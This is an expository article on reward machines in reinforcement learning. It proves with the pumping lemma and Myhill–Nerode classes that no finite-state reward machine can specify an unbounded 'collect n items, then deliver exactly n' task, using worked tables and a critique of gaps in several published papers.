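# Counting tasks that no finite-state reward machine can specify

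## Reward machines, event traces and regular languages

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events from a reinforcement-learning environment one at a time and outputs a reward after each. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for tasks in which the right reward depends on what the agent did earlier as well as on what it does now. The machine's states are its only memory, and their number is fixed. This is enough for many tasks, but not for one such as "collect some items, then deliver exactly as many", with no limit on the number of items. On that task, a reward machine of any size outputs a wrong reward for some sequence of events. The proof uses terms from reinforcement learning and automata theory, and a short construction that connects the two.

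### Rewards that depend on history

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step until the episode ends, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions.

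The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward function. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) take S and A to be finite in *Reward Machines*, the longer follow-up to the 2018 paper. The reward function has the form r(s, a, s′), so it depends only on the latest transition. Such rewards are called Markovian.

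Many ordinary instructions cannot be expressed as a reward that depends only on the current state. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove give the example of a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee, but only if someone asked for coffee beforehand. The state "coffee has just arrived" is the same whether or not a request came first, so the reward has to be a function of the history.

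The obvious repair is to add a variable to the state ("a request is outstanding") and let the reward depend on it. Bacchus and his co-authors point out that finding a good set of extra variables by hand is hard in general, especially if the enlarged state space must stay small. They start instead from a formula in a temporal logic, a language for statements about the past such as "C held at some earlier step". An algorithm then works out from the formula which facts about the past the state must include. A reward machine does the same job with an automaton in place of the formula, and the automaton's current state is the extra variable.

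### From environment steps to a trace

A reward machine reads labels rather than raw environment states. A labelling function L takes a transition (s, a, s′) and returns its label, the set of high-level propositions that hold at that step, for instance "the agent is at the coffee machine". The designer chooses these propositions from a finite list P. Since P has finitely many subsets, each possible label can serve as one letter, called an event, of a finite alphabet Σ. *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides on reward machines by Alechina and Logan, omits propositions from its definition and starts from a finite set of events, which is more convenient for proofs.

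In 2018 the labelling function took only the state the agent had reached as input, but in the later paper Toro Icarte and colleagues gave it the whole transition. Under both definitions, an episode produces a sequence of events, and the sequence so far is the trace. If c stands for collecting an item, d for delivering one and f for finishing, then ccddf is the trace of an agent that collected twice, delivered twice and finished.

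Labels deliberately discard most of what happened, but the trace must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its set-up. If two histories produce the same trace but require different rewards, no device that reads only traces can assign both rewards correctly, however much memory it has. The proofs about counting instead concern whether a finite machine can extract the necessary information from traces that contain all of it.

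### The simple reward machine

A simple reward machine has four parts:

- a finite set U of states,
- a start state u₀ in U,
- a transition function δ, which gives the next state δ(u, e) for each state u and event e,
- a reward function ρ, which gives a real number ρ(u, e) for each state u and event e.

When event e arrives while the machine is in state u, the machine outputs ρ(u, e) and moves to δ(u, e). Automata with outputs on their transitions were already known in automata theory as Mealy machines.

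In the standard example, an agent in a small grid world must go to the coffee machine and then to the office. A reward machine can specify this task with three states: u₀ (no coffee yet), u₁ (has coffee) and u₂ (errand over). The coffee event moves it from u₀ to u₁ with reward 0, and the office event moves it from u₁ to u₂ with reward 1. Every other combination of state and event leaves the state unchanged and outputs 0. Parac and his co-authors trace one short walk on a grid of 12 by 9 cells, with the coffee machine at cell (3, 6) and the office at (4, 4). They also label the initial position, which is why there is a row for step 0.

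| Step | What the agent does | Event | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | starts at (4, 6) | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 1 | moves left to (3, 6) | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | moves right to (4, 6) | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | moves down to (4, 5) | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | moves down to (4, 4) | office | u₁ → u₂ | 1 |

Suppose the agent skips the coffee and walks straight down from (4, 6). Its last move, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), is the same as in the table, but the machine is still in u₀ when the office event occurs, so the reward is 0. Since the same environment transition can give different rewards, the reward is Markovian over pairs of a grid cell and a machine state, but not over grid cells alone. This is why reward machines are useful in practice. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the environment and the machine together form an ordinary Markov decision process with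 state set S × U (plus any terminal states), so any standard learning algorithm can run on it.

The machine also rewards an agent that visits the office, fetches coffee and then returns to the office, because the first office event leaves the machine in u₀. A stricter design would send the machine to a dead end on that event. The original version of the errand has such a dead end for an agent that steps on one of the office's decorations.

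Published definitions differ in small ways that do not affect finiteness. The 2018 paper assigns rewards to pairs of machine states, the one left and the one entered, whereas the definition above assigns them to a state and an event. The first form converts to the second by setting ρ(u, e) to the reward for the pair (u, δ(u, e)). Converting back may need several copies of a state, one for each reward with which the machine can enter it, but the number of states stays finite. Some versions add terminal states at which the episode stops. These versions also fit the definition if U includes the terminal states and each one loops on every event with reward 0.

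The definition is still current. An October 2026 paper by Parac and colleagues in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* addresses what to do when sensors report events incorrectly. It uses the reward machine defined by Toro Icarte and his co-authors, with one state designated as accepting and one as rejecting, and with rewards on pairs of states as in 2018.

### The general form

Simple reward machines are a special case of reward machines. In the general form, each machine state outputs a reward function over environment transitions, and the agent receives the value of that function at (s, a, s′). For example, while it carries coffee, the function could give a slightly higher reward for each step that brings the agent nearer the office, even if no event encodes the distance.

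A general reward machine's rewards can depend on details that the labels leave out, but in a finite environment this does not overcome the limits of a finite machine. If S and A are finite, there are only |S|²·|A| triples (s, a, s′), and each triple can itself serve as a letter. The general machine then becomes a simple one with the same states over this larger alphabet. On the letter (s, a, s′) in state u, it moves to δ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and outputs the number that u's reward function assigns to (s, a, s′). Because the alphabet is still finite, whatever holds for all simple machines over finite alphabets also holds for general ones, with strings of transitions in place of strings of events. Conversely, Toro Icarte and colleagues show that every simple machine is a special case of the general form.

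In an infinite environment, however, the state could include an unbounded tally of items. The machine would then not need to count, because a general reward machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward function.

### Finite automata and regular languages

A deterministic finite automaton, like a simple reward machine, has a finite set of states, a start state, a finite alphabet and a transition function, but it has a set of accepting states instead of a reward function. It reads a string letter by letter from the start state and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. Its language is the set of all strings it accepts. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

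To show that a language is regular, one needs a finite automaton that accepts every string in the language and rejects all others. An automaton that accepts every string accepts all traces with equal numbers of collections and deliveries, but it does not recognise equality because it also accepts the unequal traces.

Regular languages can also be described by regular expressions, which build patterns from single letters by joining patterns in sequence, choosing between them, or repeating one any number of times, which is written with a star. Kleene's theorem states that regular expressions and finite automata describe the same languages. For example, c\*d\* stands for any number of c's followed by any number of d's, and the two numbers need not be equal. This language is infinite, but an automaton for it needs only three states: one for "only c's so far", one for "now among the d's", and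 one for "a c came after a d", which it never leaves.

### What it means to specify a task

Here, a task assigns a reward to every non-empty trace. A reward machine specifies the task if, for every trace that can occur, the reward it outputs at the last step is the one the task assigns to that trace. Since every non-empty prefix of such a trace can also occur, this condition fixes the reward at every step.

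Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use "encode" for the same requirement, that the machine's reward sequence equal the true one on every trajectory of the environment. They add that two machines can encode the same rewards and still disagree on label sequences that the environment never produces, so the definition needs the phrase "that can occur". The requirement covers only the rewards themselves, not whether a different, easier reward scheme could lead an optimal agent to the same behaviour.

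### From rewards to regular languages

Reward machines output numbers, while finite automata only accept or reject, so results about regular languages do not automatically apply to reward machines. The following statement provides the connection needed to apply them.

For any simple reward machine with state set U and any real number r, let K(r) be the set of traces on which the machine's last output reward is r. Then K(r) is regular, and an automaton with at most 2|U| states accepts it.

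An automaton can simulate the machine and store one extra bit that records whether the latest reward was r. It needs this bit because the machine can enter the same state with different rewards. In the coffee example, the machine enters u₂ from u₁ with reward 1, then re-enters u₂ through the loop with reward 0.

Let the automaton's 2|U| states be the pairs (u, b), where u is in U and b is 0 or 1. The start state is (u₀, 0). On event e, the automaton moves from (u, b) to (δ(u, e), b′), where b′ is 1 if ρ(u, e) = r and 0 otherwise. The accepting states are the pairs with b = 1.

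To show that this automaton accepts exactly K(r), we prove by induction that after any trace w it is in state (u, b), where u is the reward machine's state after w, and b is 1 exactly when w is non-empty and its last reward was r. This is true for the empty trace by the choice of start state. Suppose it is true for w, and let one more event e arrive. The reward machine outputs ρ(u, e) and moves to δ(u, e). The first component of the automaton's state makes the same move, and by the rule for b′ the bit becomes 1 exactly when ρ(u, e) = r. So the claim is true for w followed by e, and hence for every trace. The automaton therefore accepts a trace exactly when its last reward was r.

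For the coffee machine with r = 1, the construction gives six pairs, but the automaton can reach only four: (u₀, 0), (u₁, 0), (u₂, 1) and (u₂, 0). The only accepting pair of these four is (u₂, 1), and the automaton is in it only at the moment the agent completes the errand.

The contrapositive of this statement gives a way to show that no reward machine can specify a task. Suppose every string of events can occur and, for some reward value r, the traces to which the task assigns r form a non-regular language. A reward machine that specified the task would have this language as its K(r), but K(r) is always regular. Hence no reward machine can specify the task, whatever states it has and regardless of how well it handles the other reward values.

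Xu and colleagues prove a closely related result. Their automaton reads label-reward pairs and accepts a sequence exactly when the machine would output those rewards on those labels. It needs one more state than the machine, a sink for sequences that contain a wrong reward. Their alphabet formally includes all real numbers, which makes it infinite, but a given machine outputs only finitely many values, so the others can be removed. They use the automaton to bound the length of sequence needed to distinguish two machines. For questions about a single reward value, the version with the extra bit is more direct because its automaton reads plain traces.

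Conversely, a finite automaton for a set of traces can be turned into a reward machine with the same states. The machine outputs 1 on every transition into an accepting state and 0 on every other transition, so it gives a reward of 1 exactly on the traces in the set. Alechina and Logan describe a conversion of this sort for what they call task completion machines, which give a non-zero reward only on the step that ends the task. Therefore, if every string of events can occur, a task with rewards 0 and 1 has a reward machine if and only if its set of rewarded traces is regular.

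Tasks with more reward values must also have only finitely many of them. A machine has |U|·|Σ| combinations of state and event, so it can output at most that many different values. It therefore cannot specify a task that gives n points on the finishing step after n deliveries, for every n. One state suffices for giving one point per delivery, because the agent's return adds up the points. If there are finitely many values and each has a regular set of traces, the automata for the separate values can run in parallel as a single machine.

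This agrees with the characterisation that Toro Icarte and colleagues give for the general form. They say a reward machine can express a history-dependent reward if the reward distinguishes histories only by which of a finite set of regular expressions they match. They add that a machine cannot express rewards that depend on properties beyond regular expressions, "such as counting how many times a state has been reached". They support this only by citing the equivalence of regular languages and finite automata. Taken literally, the counting example is too strong, since a machine with four states can count to three. The limitation applies to counts without an upper limit.

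Later papers discuss the same limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) states that no single reward machine can represent its counting task for every number N. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says it adds a stack because reward machines are restricted to regular languages.

### The matched-delivery task

"Collect n items, then deliver exactly n" can mean two things. If the designer picks n beforehand, say n = 3, the task is finite and a small machine can check it. In the harder reading, the agent may collect any number of items and must then deliver the same number, so a single machine has to output the right reward for every n.

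The matched-delivery task has three events, c (collection), d (delivery) and f (finish). It assigns reward 1 to traces of the form cⁿdⁿf with n ≥ 1, and reward 0 to every other trace.

| Trace | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| cdf | 1 | one collected, one delivered |
| ccddf | 1 | two collected, two delivered |
| ccdf | 0 | one delivery too few |
| ccdddf | 0 | one delivery too many |
| cdcdf | 0 | numbers agree, order is wrong |
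| ccdd | 0 | the agent has not finished |
| f | 0 | nothing collected |

The task includes an explicit finish event, f, which could stand for pressing a button or walking through an exit. Without it, the reward would have to be given at the nth delivery, before it is known whether the agent will make another, so there would be no definite point at which to judge "exactly n". The agent must also make all its collections before any deliveries, so cdcdf earns nothing even though the agent collected two items and delivered two.

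A step has no event when nothing relevant happens, such as when the agent walks from one shelf to the next. On these empty steps, the machine stays in the same state and gives reward 0, as in the coffee example. A trace therefore lists only the c's, d's and f's. This restricts the machine, because one that changed state on empty steps could measure time. The restriction fits the task, because the reward does not depend on how long the agent takes.

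The episode ends at the finish event f, so strings such as cdfc, in which events follow f, never occur, and a machine might output anything on them. We can fix this by redirecting every transition on f to a terminal state that loops with reward 0. This adds at most one state and leaves the reward unchanged on every trace that can occur. If the original machine specified the matched-delivery task, the modified machine's K(1) is exactly {cⁿdⁿf : n ≥ 1}, and an automaton with at most 2(|U| + 1) states accepts that set. So whether any reward machine can specify the task, when the agent is free to collect and deliver in any order, depends on whether that set is a regular language.

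## The pumping lemma applied to "collect n items, then deliver exactly n"

The set {cⁿdⁿf : n ≥ 1} is not regular, so no reward machine specifies the matched-delivery task. The usual proof uses the pumping lemma, by which every long enough string in a regular language has a nonempty section that can be repeated or removed without leaving the language. This holds because an automaton that reads at least as many events as it has states must revisit a state. It then responds to later events in the same way whether the events between the two visits occurred once, several times or not at all.

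### Statement and proof

The University of Calgary lecture handout *Proof of the Pumping Lemma* gives the lemma in its standard form. The version below replaces strings with traces.

For every regular language A there is a number p ≥ 1 such that, for every trace s in A with at least p events, there are traces x, y and z with s = xyz for which

- y contains at least one event,
- xy contains at most p events,
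- xyⁱz is in A for every i ≥ 0.

Here yⁱ stands for i copies of y in a row. Setting i = 0 deletes y, i = 1 leaves s unchanged, and larger values repeat y, which gives the pumping lemma its name. The pumping length p depends on the language but not on the trace s.

For the proof, take an automaton that accepts exactly A and let p be the number of its states. Let s be a trace in A with at least p events. Write q₀ for the start state and qₘ for the state after the first m events of s. The list q₀, q₁, …, qₚ has p + 1 entries, but the automaton has only p states, so some state appears twice by the pigeonhole principle. Hence qⱼ = qₖ for some j < k ≤ p.

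Let x be the first j events of s, y the events from number j + 1 to number k, and z the rest. Then y contains k − j ≥ 1 events, and xy contains k ≤ p events. Reading x takes the automaton from q₀ to qⱼ, and reading y takes it from qⱼ back to qⱼ. The automaton is therefore in qⱼ after reading xyⁱ, for every i ≥ 0. Reading z then takes it to the same state it reaches after reading s. That state is accepting because s is in A, so xyⁱz is also in A.

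### The lemma as a game

Treating the pumping lemma as a game between two people makes it easier to track which parts one may choose and which parts one has to accept. The claimant says that some finite automaton accepts exactly the language A, and the refuter wants to show that none does.

| Move | Player | Choice | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | claimant | a number p | p ≥ 1 |
| 2 | refuter | a trace s | s is in A and has at least p events |
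| 3 | claimant | a split s = xyz | y is non-empty, xy has at most p events |
| 4 | refuter | a number i | i ≥ 0 |

The refuter wins if xyⁱz is not in A, and otherwise the claimant wins. If A is regular, the claimant can always win by announcing the number of states in a finite automaton that recognizes A and splitting s at the first repeated state. So if the refuter has a strategy that beats every p and every legal split, A is not regular. The refuter chooses s after seeing p, so s may depend on p, and chooses i after seeing the split.

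### Matched delivery

Let A be {cⁿdⁿf : n ≥ 1}, and suppose the claimant announces p. The refuter answers with cᵖdᵖf, which is in A and has 2p + 1 events.

The claimant must now place xy within the first p events, which are all c's, so y = cᵏ for some k between 1 and p. The refuter chooses i = 2, which gives cᵖ⁺ᵏdᵖf. On this trace the agent finishes with k items undelivered, so the trace is not in A and the refuter wins. (The refuter could also win with i = 0, because cᵖ⁻ᵏdᵖf has k deliveries too many.) This strategy works for every p and k, so A is not regular. A reward machine for the matched-delivery task would yield a finite automaton for A, so no such machine exists when the agent can collect and deliver in any order.

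The same argument works on a reward machine directly, without an automaton that accepts or rejects. Suppose a machine with p states reads a run of c's. It must revisit a state within the first p of them, so for some k between 1 and p, cᵖ and cᵖ⁺ᵏ lead to the same state. From that state, the remaining events dᵖf produce the same outputs, so the machine gives cᵖdᵖf and cᵖ⁺ᵏdᵖf the same final reward. The task assigns 1 to the first and 0 to the second, so at least one of the machine's rewards is wrong.

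This version shows that every machine with p states makes an error on some trace with at most 2p collections and p deliveries, even if its designers knew it would fail somewhere. It also avoids the extra bit that the conversion to automata used to record the latest reward, because at least one more event follows the repeated state, and the reward for that event depends only on the state and the event.

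### A machine that counts to three

An eight-state machine shows where the error comes from. The states u₀, u₁ and u₂ stand for zero, one and two collections, and u₃ stands for three or more. The states v₂, v₁ and v₀ stand for two, one and no deliveries still to make. The last state, t, covers both finished episodes and mistakes. Only the transition on f from v₀ has a non-zero reward.

| State | on c | on d | on f |
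|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | u₁ | t | t |
| u₁ | u₂ | v₀ | t |
| u₂ | u₃ | v₁ | t |
| u₃ | u₃ | v₂ | t |
| v₂ | t | v₁ | t |
| v₁ | t | v₀ | t |
| v₀ | t | t | t, reward 1 |
| t | t | t | t |

The machine is correct on every trace with at most three collections. On a fourth c it stays in u₃, so from then on it behaves as it would after three.

| Trace | States after each event | Machine's reward | Task's reward |
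|---|---|---|---|
| ccddf | u₁ u₂ v₁ v₀ t | 1 | 1 |
| cccdddf | u₁ u₂ u₃ v₂ v₁ v₀ t | 1 | 1 |
| ccccdddf | u₁ u₂ u₃ u₃ v₂ v₁ v₀ t | 1 | 0 |
| ccccddddf | u₁ u₂ u₃ u₃ v₂ v₁ v₀ t t | 0 | 1 |

Since c³ and c⁴ lead to the same state, the machine cannot reward cccdddf without also rewarding ccccdddf, which leaves an item undelivered. Redesigning the delivery states cannot help. If four deliveries from u₃ earn the reward instead, the machine correctly rewards ccccddddf, but it also wrongly rewards cccddddf, where the agent has delivered four items after collecting three. If both three and four deliveries earn it, the machine makes both errors. The designer can fix this only by adding a separate state for four collections (with a matching delivery state), but then four and five collections lead to the same state.

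The loop on u₃ corresponds to y in the pumping lemma, with y = c. For p = 8, the general argument compares c⁸d⁸f with c⁹d⁸f. The machine outputs 0 on both, which is wrong for c⁸d⁸f. The error can therefore be on the original trace rather than the pumped one, and either error shows that the machine does not specify the task.

### Common mistakes

Most faulty pumping proofs choose a specific value for the pumping length p, which should be left arbitrary. A proof that sets p = 4 and pumps ccccddddf rules out only automata with up to four states. The trace has to be written in terms of p, such as cᵖdᵖf, so that the argument covers every possible pumping length.

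Choosing the split is a worse error, because it can "prove" something false. Consider the traces that consist of an even number of c's followed by f. Take s = c²ᵖf, let y be a single c, and repeat it once. The result has an odd number of c's, so it lies outside the language. But the language is regular, because it is accepted by an automaton with four states, one each for an even count, an odd count, a correct finish and everything else. The claimant would have chosen y = cc, which keeps every pumped trace in the language. A valid proof has to show that every legal split fails. For cᵖdᵖf this takes one line, because the bound on xy forces every y to consist of c's.

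The lemma also applies only to traces of length at least p. The language whose only trace is cdf is regular, as every finite language is, yet repeating any part of cdf gives a trace outside it. The lemma still holds for any p above 3, because the language has no trace that long. The refuter must choose s from the language, because the lemma doesn't apply to traces that earn no reward.

The pumping lemma can only show that a language is not regular. Every regular language has the pumping property, so a language without it is not regular, as course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County explain. A language with the property may still be non-regular. For such cases, *Pumping lemma*, a chapter of lecture notes from Trinity College Dublin, points to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which gives a necessary and sufficient condition for regularity.

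### Richer event alphabets

Real labelling functions usually output more than three events. Suppose the alphabet also contains b (the agent passes a doorway) and r (it recharges its battery), neither of which matters to the task. Let M be the set of traces that become cⁿdⁿf for some n ≥ 1 when every b and r is deleted. For example, cbcrdbdf is in M.

Such extra events give the claimant harmless places to put the loop. If the refuter starts from bᵖcᵖdᵖf, the claimant wins by taking y = b, because passing a doorway more often changes nothing. The refuter can avoid this by choosing the trace carefully, but intersecting M with a regular language is more systematic. The intersection of two regular languages is regular, so if M were regular, the set of traces in M that match the pattern c\*d\*f would be regular too. The pattern excludes every trace with a doorway or a recharge, leaving exactly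 {cⁿdⁿf : n ≥ 1}. That set is not regular, so M is not regular either, and the proof needs no new pumping.

In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), Rabin and Scott construct an automaton for the intersection of two languages. Each of its states is a pair, with one state from each language's automaton. Each event updates both states as it would in the separate automata, and a pair is accepting when both its states are. An automaton for the pattern c\*d\*f needs four states, so if M had an automaton with m states, the construction would give one for {cⁿdⁿf : n ≥ 1} with at most 4m states.

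Intersection combines well with complements, which Rabin and Scott obtain by exchanging accepting and non-accepting states. Take a task that gives reward −1 on f whenever the agent first collects some number of items and then delivers a different number, and 0 otherwise. The traces with reward −1 have the form cⁱdʲf with i ≠ j. Pumping them directly is awkward. If the refuter tries cᵖdᵖ⁺¹f, the claimant can answer with y = cc (when p is at least 2), and adding or removing pairs of c's never makes the two numbers equal. The refuter can still win by taking p c's followed by p + p! d's, where p! is the product of the numbers from 1 to p. Any loop has k c's with k ≤ p, so k divides p!, and adding p!/k copies of the loop raises the number of c's to p + p!, which equals the number of d's.

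A shorter argument avoids the factorial. If the set of traces with reward −1 were regular, its complement would be too, and so would the part of the complement that matches cc\*dd\*f (at least one c, then at least one d, then f). But that part is {cⁿdⁿf : n ≥ 1}, which is not regular.

The pattern must be regular, and its intersection with the set of task traces must equal a language already known to be non-regular. Showing that the task's traces include every cⁿdⁿf is not enough, because the regular language c\*d\*f includes them too. The traces in the intersection must also be possible in the environment.

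### Where the lemma comes from

Rabin and Scott's lemma applies when an automaton with r states accepts a "tape", their word for a string, of length at least r. The tape then contains a non-empty section that can be deleted or repeated any number of times, and the automaton will still accept the result. The proof is the pigeonhole argument given above. Rabin and Scott describe all the results in that part of their paper as "quite evident from the literature" and refer to earlier work by Burks and Wang.

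They wanted the lemma for a test of whether an automaton accepts infinitely many tapes. It does if and only if it accepts a tape whose length is at least r and less than 2r, and there are only finitely many such tapes to try. Their lemma does not state that the loop lies near the beginning, although they derive that bound in proving the test.

Without the bound on xy, a refuter can still use cᵖdᵖf but has to consider more loops. Repeating a loop of only c's or only d's makes the numbers of c's and d's unequal. Repeating a loop that contains both puts a c after a d, and repeating a loop that contains f gives a trace with two f's. With the bound, the refuter only has to consider loops of c's.

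Rabin and Scott also note that the lemma implies that no finite automaton accepts exactly the tapes of the form 0ⁿ10ⁿ (a run of zeros, a one, and an equally long run of zeros). They had already shown this earlier in the same paper using Myhill's method, which compares histories instead of pumping them.

Textbooks differ on whom they credit with the pumping lemma. A University of Cambridge teaching sheet attributes it to Bar-Hillel, Perles and Shamir (1961), in *On formal properties of simple phrase structure grammars*. They proved a corresponding lemma for context-free languages, the larger class that automata with a stack can accept. The version for regular languages follows as a simpler case, but Rabin and Scott had published it two years earlier.

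### What the reward-machine papers prove

The example 0ⁿ10ⁿ has almost the same form as the task that *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) uses to motivate a machine with counters. In the paper's grid world, an agent sees the letter A some number N of times before a B replaces it. The agent must then observe B once and C exactly N times, so the rewarded sequences are AᴺBCᴺ. The paper states that this task "cannot be expressed as a reward machine". It argues that the reward depends on counting how often the agent has reached a state, and that regular expressions cannot describe such a property. The claim about regular expressions needs a proof, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives one. The appendix does prove other results, including that an automaton with counters can emulate any reward machine.

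The missing proof starts with a machine that has p states and outputs 1 at the last step of AᵖBCᵖ. Counting the start state, the machine passes through p + 1 states while reading Aᵖ, so it visits some state twice. Repeating the loop between those visits adds k more A's, for some k between 1 and p. The machine therefore also outputs 1 at the last step of Aᵖ⁺ᵏBCᵖ, when the agent still has k observations of C to make. The proof should pump up rather than down because the task ends as soon as the numbers match. An episode that began Aᵖ⁻ᵏB would stop k events before the end of Aᵖ⁻ᵏBCᵖ, so that full trace cannot occur.

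The argument works only if N is unbounded across episodes. Bester and colleagues say they draw N uniformly from the natural numbers, but no such distribution exists, because equal probabilities for infinitely many numbers cannot add up to 1. Any implementation has to cap N or use another distribution. With a cap, a large enough finite reward machine can specify the task.

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* claims that, for the simpler pattern AᴺBᴺ, a reward machine exists for any individual N but no single machine covers all N. Both claims are correct, though the main text doesn't prove either. The second follows from pumping AᵖBᵖ up to Aᵖ⁺ᵏBᵖ, as before.

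The experiments in the two papers do not test the impossibility claim, and no finite set of runs could. For a related task, AᴺBCDᴺ, Bester and colleagues work around the limit by giving their reward-machine baselines a separate machine for each N, and they report that the number of states grows linearly with the task's complexity. The numerical experiment on the Runtime Monitoring Language restricts N to between 1 and 10, where a finite machine is again possible in principle.

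Bester's master's thesis, *Counting Reward Automata* (2024), grew out of the first paper and comes closer to a proof. He shows that every reward machine is a Moore machine, an automaton whose output depends on its current state. He then uses a known conversion from Moore machines to automata that accept or reject, and concludes that a reward machine can distinguish histories only by regular properties. His conversion serves the same purpose as the one with the extra bit. He cites Eilenberg (1974) for the remaining step, that counting is not a regular property.

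His example for that step is the instruction to collect and deliver exactly one coffee for each person in the office. The pumping argument applies only if the number of people has no upper limit. In an office with at most 20 people, the machine never needs to count past 20.

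## Myhill–Nerode classes and the histories a machine must tell apart

The pumping proof ends with two histories, cᵖ and cᵖ⁺ᵏ, that lead a machine to the same state although the task assigns them different rewards when dᵖf follows. These histories belong to different Myhill–Nerode classes, because two histories share a class exactly when every continuation earns the same rewards after both. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest correct reward machine has as many states as there are classes. If there are infinitely many classes, no reward machine specifies the task.

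### Equivalent histories

A history is any trace, including the empty one, that further events may follow. Let R(w) be the reward that a task assigns to the non-empty trace w. Two histories g and h are equivalent if R(gz) = R(hz) for every non-empty string of events z. This means that the agent earns the same rewards after g as after h, whatever happens next. Comparing only the reward at the last step of z is enough, because every shorter non-empty prefix of z is also a continuation.

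If R(gz) ≠ R(hz) for some z, then z is a distinguishing continuation for g and h. A Myhill–Nerode class consists of all the histories equivalent to a given one.

The coffee errand has three classes. The continuation "office" yields a reward of 1 after a history in which the agent has just fetched coffee, and 0 after the empty history or a completed errand. The continuation "coffee, then office" yields 1 after the empty history and 0 after a completed errand. The three-state machine for the errand is therefore as small as possible.

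Textbooks usually state the theorem for languages and include the empty continuation, so an accepted string is never equivalent to a rejected one. Under that definition, the trace that has just earned the reward is not equivalent to the same trace with one more step, so the coffee errand has four classes, one for each reachable state of the automaton built earlier. In the reward version, these two traces are equivalent because no further reward follows either. For a task with rewards 0 and 1, including the empty continuation splits each class into at most two, so the number of classes is finite under one definition exactly when it is finite under the other.

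### The theorem in its reward form

Suppose that every string of events can occur (an environment that rules some out may need fewer states). Then:

- if a reward machine with m states specifies a task, the task has at most m classes,
- if a task has a finite number k of classes, some reward machine with k states specifies it.

For the first part, suppose two histories g and h lead a machine that specifies the task to the same state. Any continuation z then produces the same outputs after g as after h. These outputs are the task's rewards, so R(gz) = R(hz) for every z, and g and h are equivalent. Histories from different classes must therefore lead to different states, so the machine has at least as many states as there are classes.

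For the second part, we build a machine whose states are the classes, writing [h] for the class of h. The machine starts in the class of the empty history. On event e, it moves from [h] to [he] and outputs R(he).

A class usually contains many histories, so we must check that the definition does not depend on which one represents it. Let g and h be equivalent. Then R(ge) = R(he), because e is a continuation, so the output is the same. For any z, the string ez is also a continuation of both g and h, so R(gez) = R(hez). Therefore ge and he are equivalent, and the next state is the same. By induction, the machine is in state [h] after reading h, and on the next event e it outputs R(he), as the task requires.

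Because R(he) depends only on the class of h and the event e, a finite number of classes implies that the task has finitely many reward values. The proof therefore doesn't need this as a separate assumption.

If there are k classes, a machine with k states must use one state for each class, so the classes determine all its transitions and outputs. The smallest machine is therefore unique apart from the names of its states.

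The construction also works with infinitely many classes, but the resulting machine has infinitely many states. Trinity College Dublin's *The Myhill-Nerode theorem* assigns to each string w the set of all continuations z for which wz is in the language, then builds from these sets an automaton that "may or may not be finite".

A designer can show that a finite machine exists without finding the exact classes. Rabin and Scott include a weaker condition in their statement of the theorem. Applied to rewards, the condition is that histories can be divided into finitely many groups so that a history's group and the next event determine both the reward and the next group. These groups may separate equivalent histories, in which case the resulting machine has more states than necessary.

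### Two theorems from 1957 and 1958

The name Myhill–Nerode covers two slightly different results. In the theorem that Rabin and Scott credit to John Myhill, two strings x and y are equivalent if, for all strings z and w, zxw and zyw are either both in the language or both outside it. Each string defines a map that sends every state of an automaton to the state the automaton reaches after reading that string. An automaton with r states has at most rʳ such maps, so the proof bounds the number of classes by rʳ.

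Rabin and Scott note that Myhill's bound of r^r equivalence classes, for an automaton with r states, can become very large. They turn to a theorem of Anil Nerode that considers only what follows a history, which lowers the bound to r. For r = 3, the bounds are 27 and 3. Reward machines need only Nerode's version because a machine always starts in the same state and its past is fixed by the time the next event arrives.

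Nerode published his theorem in 1958 in *Linear automaton transformations*. It used a more complicated kind of automaton, which Rabin and Scott simplified. Myhill's work circulated less formally. Arto Salomaa, who attended Myhill's seminar at Berkeley in the spring of 1957, recalls in *Myhill, Church and Others* that there were no lecture notes at the time, but that Myhill wrote some later that year and they also became a technical report. Myhill's examples of automata were combination locks, cash registers and digital computers. His definition had no fixed set of accepting states, so one automaton could represent several languages, depending on which states one chose as accepting. Reward machines with several reward values use a single set of states in a similar way.

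### The classes of the matched-delivery task

Let i and j be different positive integers. The continuation dⁱf earns 1 after cⁱ but 0 after cʲ, because in the second case the agent has collected j items and delivered i. So c, cc, ccc and so on all lie in different classes, and no finite-state reward machine specifies the task.

The table gives the reward at the last step for several histories (rows) and continuations (columns).

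| History | f | df | ddf | dddf | cddf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cc | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ccc | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ccd | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ccdd | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows for c and ccd differ only in the last column. Both histories leave one item to deliver, but after c the agent may still collect another, while after ccd collecting again would break the required order. A machine that stored only the number of undelivered items would treat the two histories alike and make a mistake on one of them.

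Going through all possible histories in this way gives the complete list of classes.

| Histories in the class | Continuations that earn 1 |
|---|---|
| the empty history | cⁿdⁿf, for n ≥ 1 |
| cⁱ, one class for each i ≥ 1 | cᵐdⁱ⁺ᵐf, for m ≥ 0 |
| cᵏ⁺ʲdʲ with j ≥ 1, one class for each k ≥ 0 | dᵏf |
| all other histories | none |

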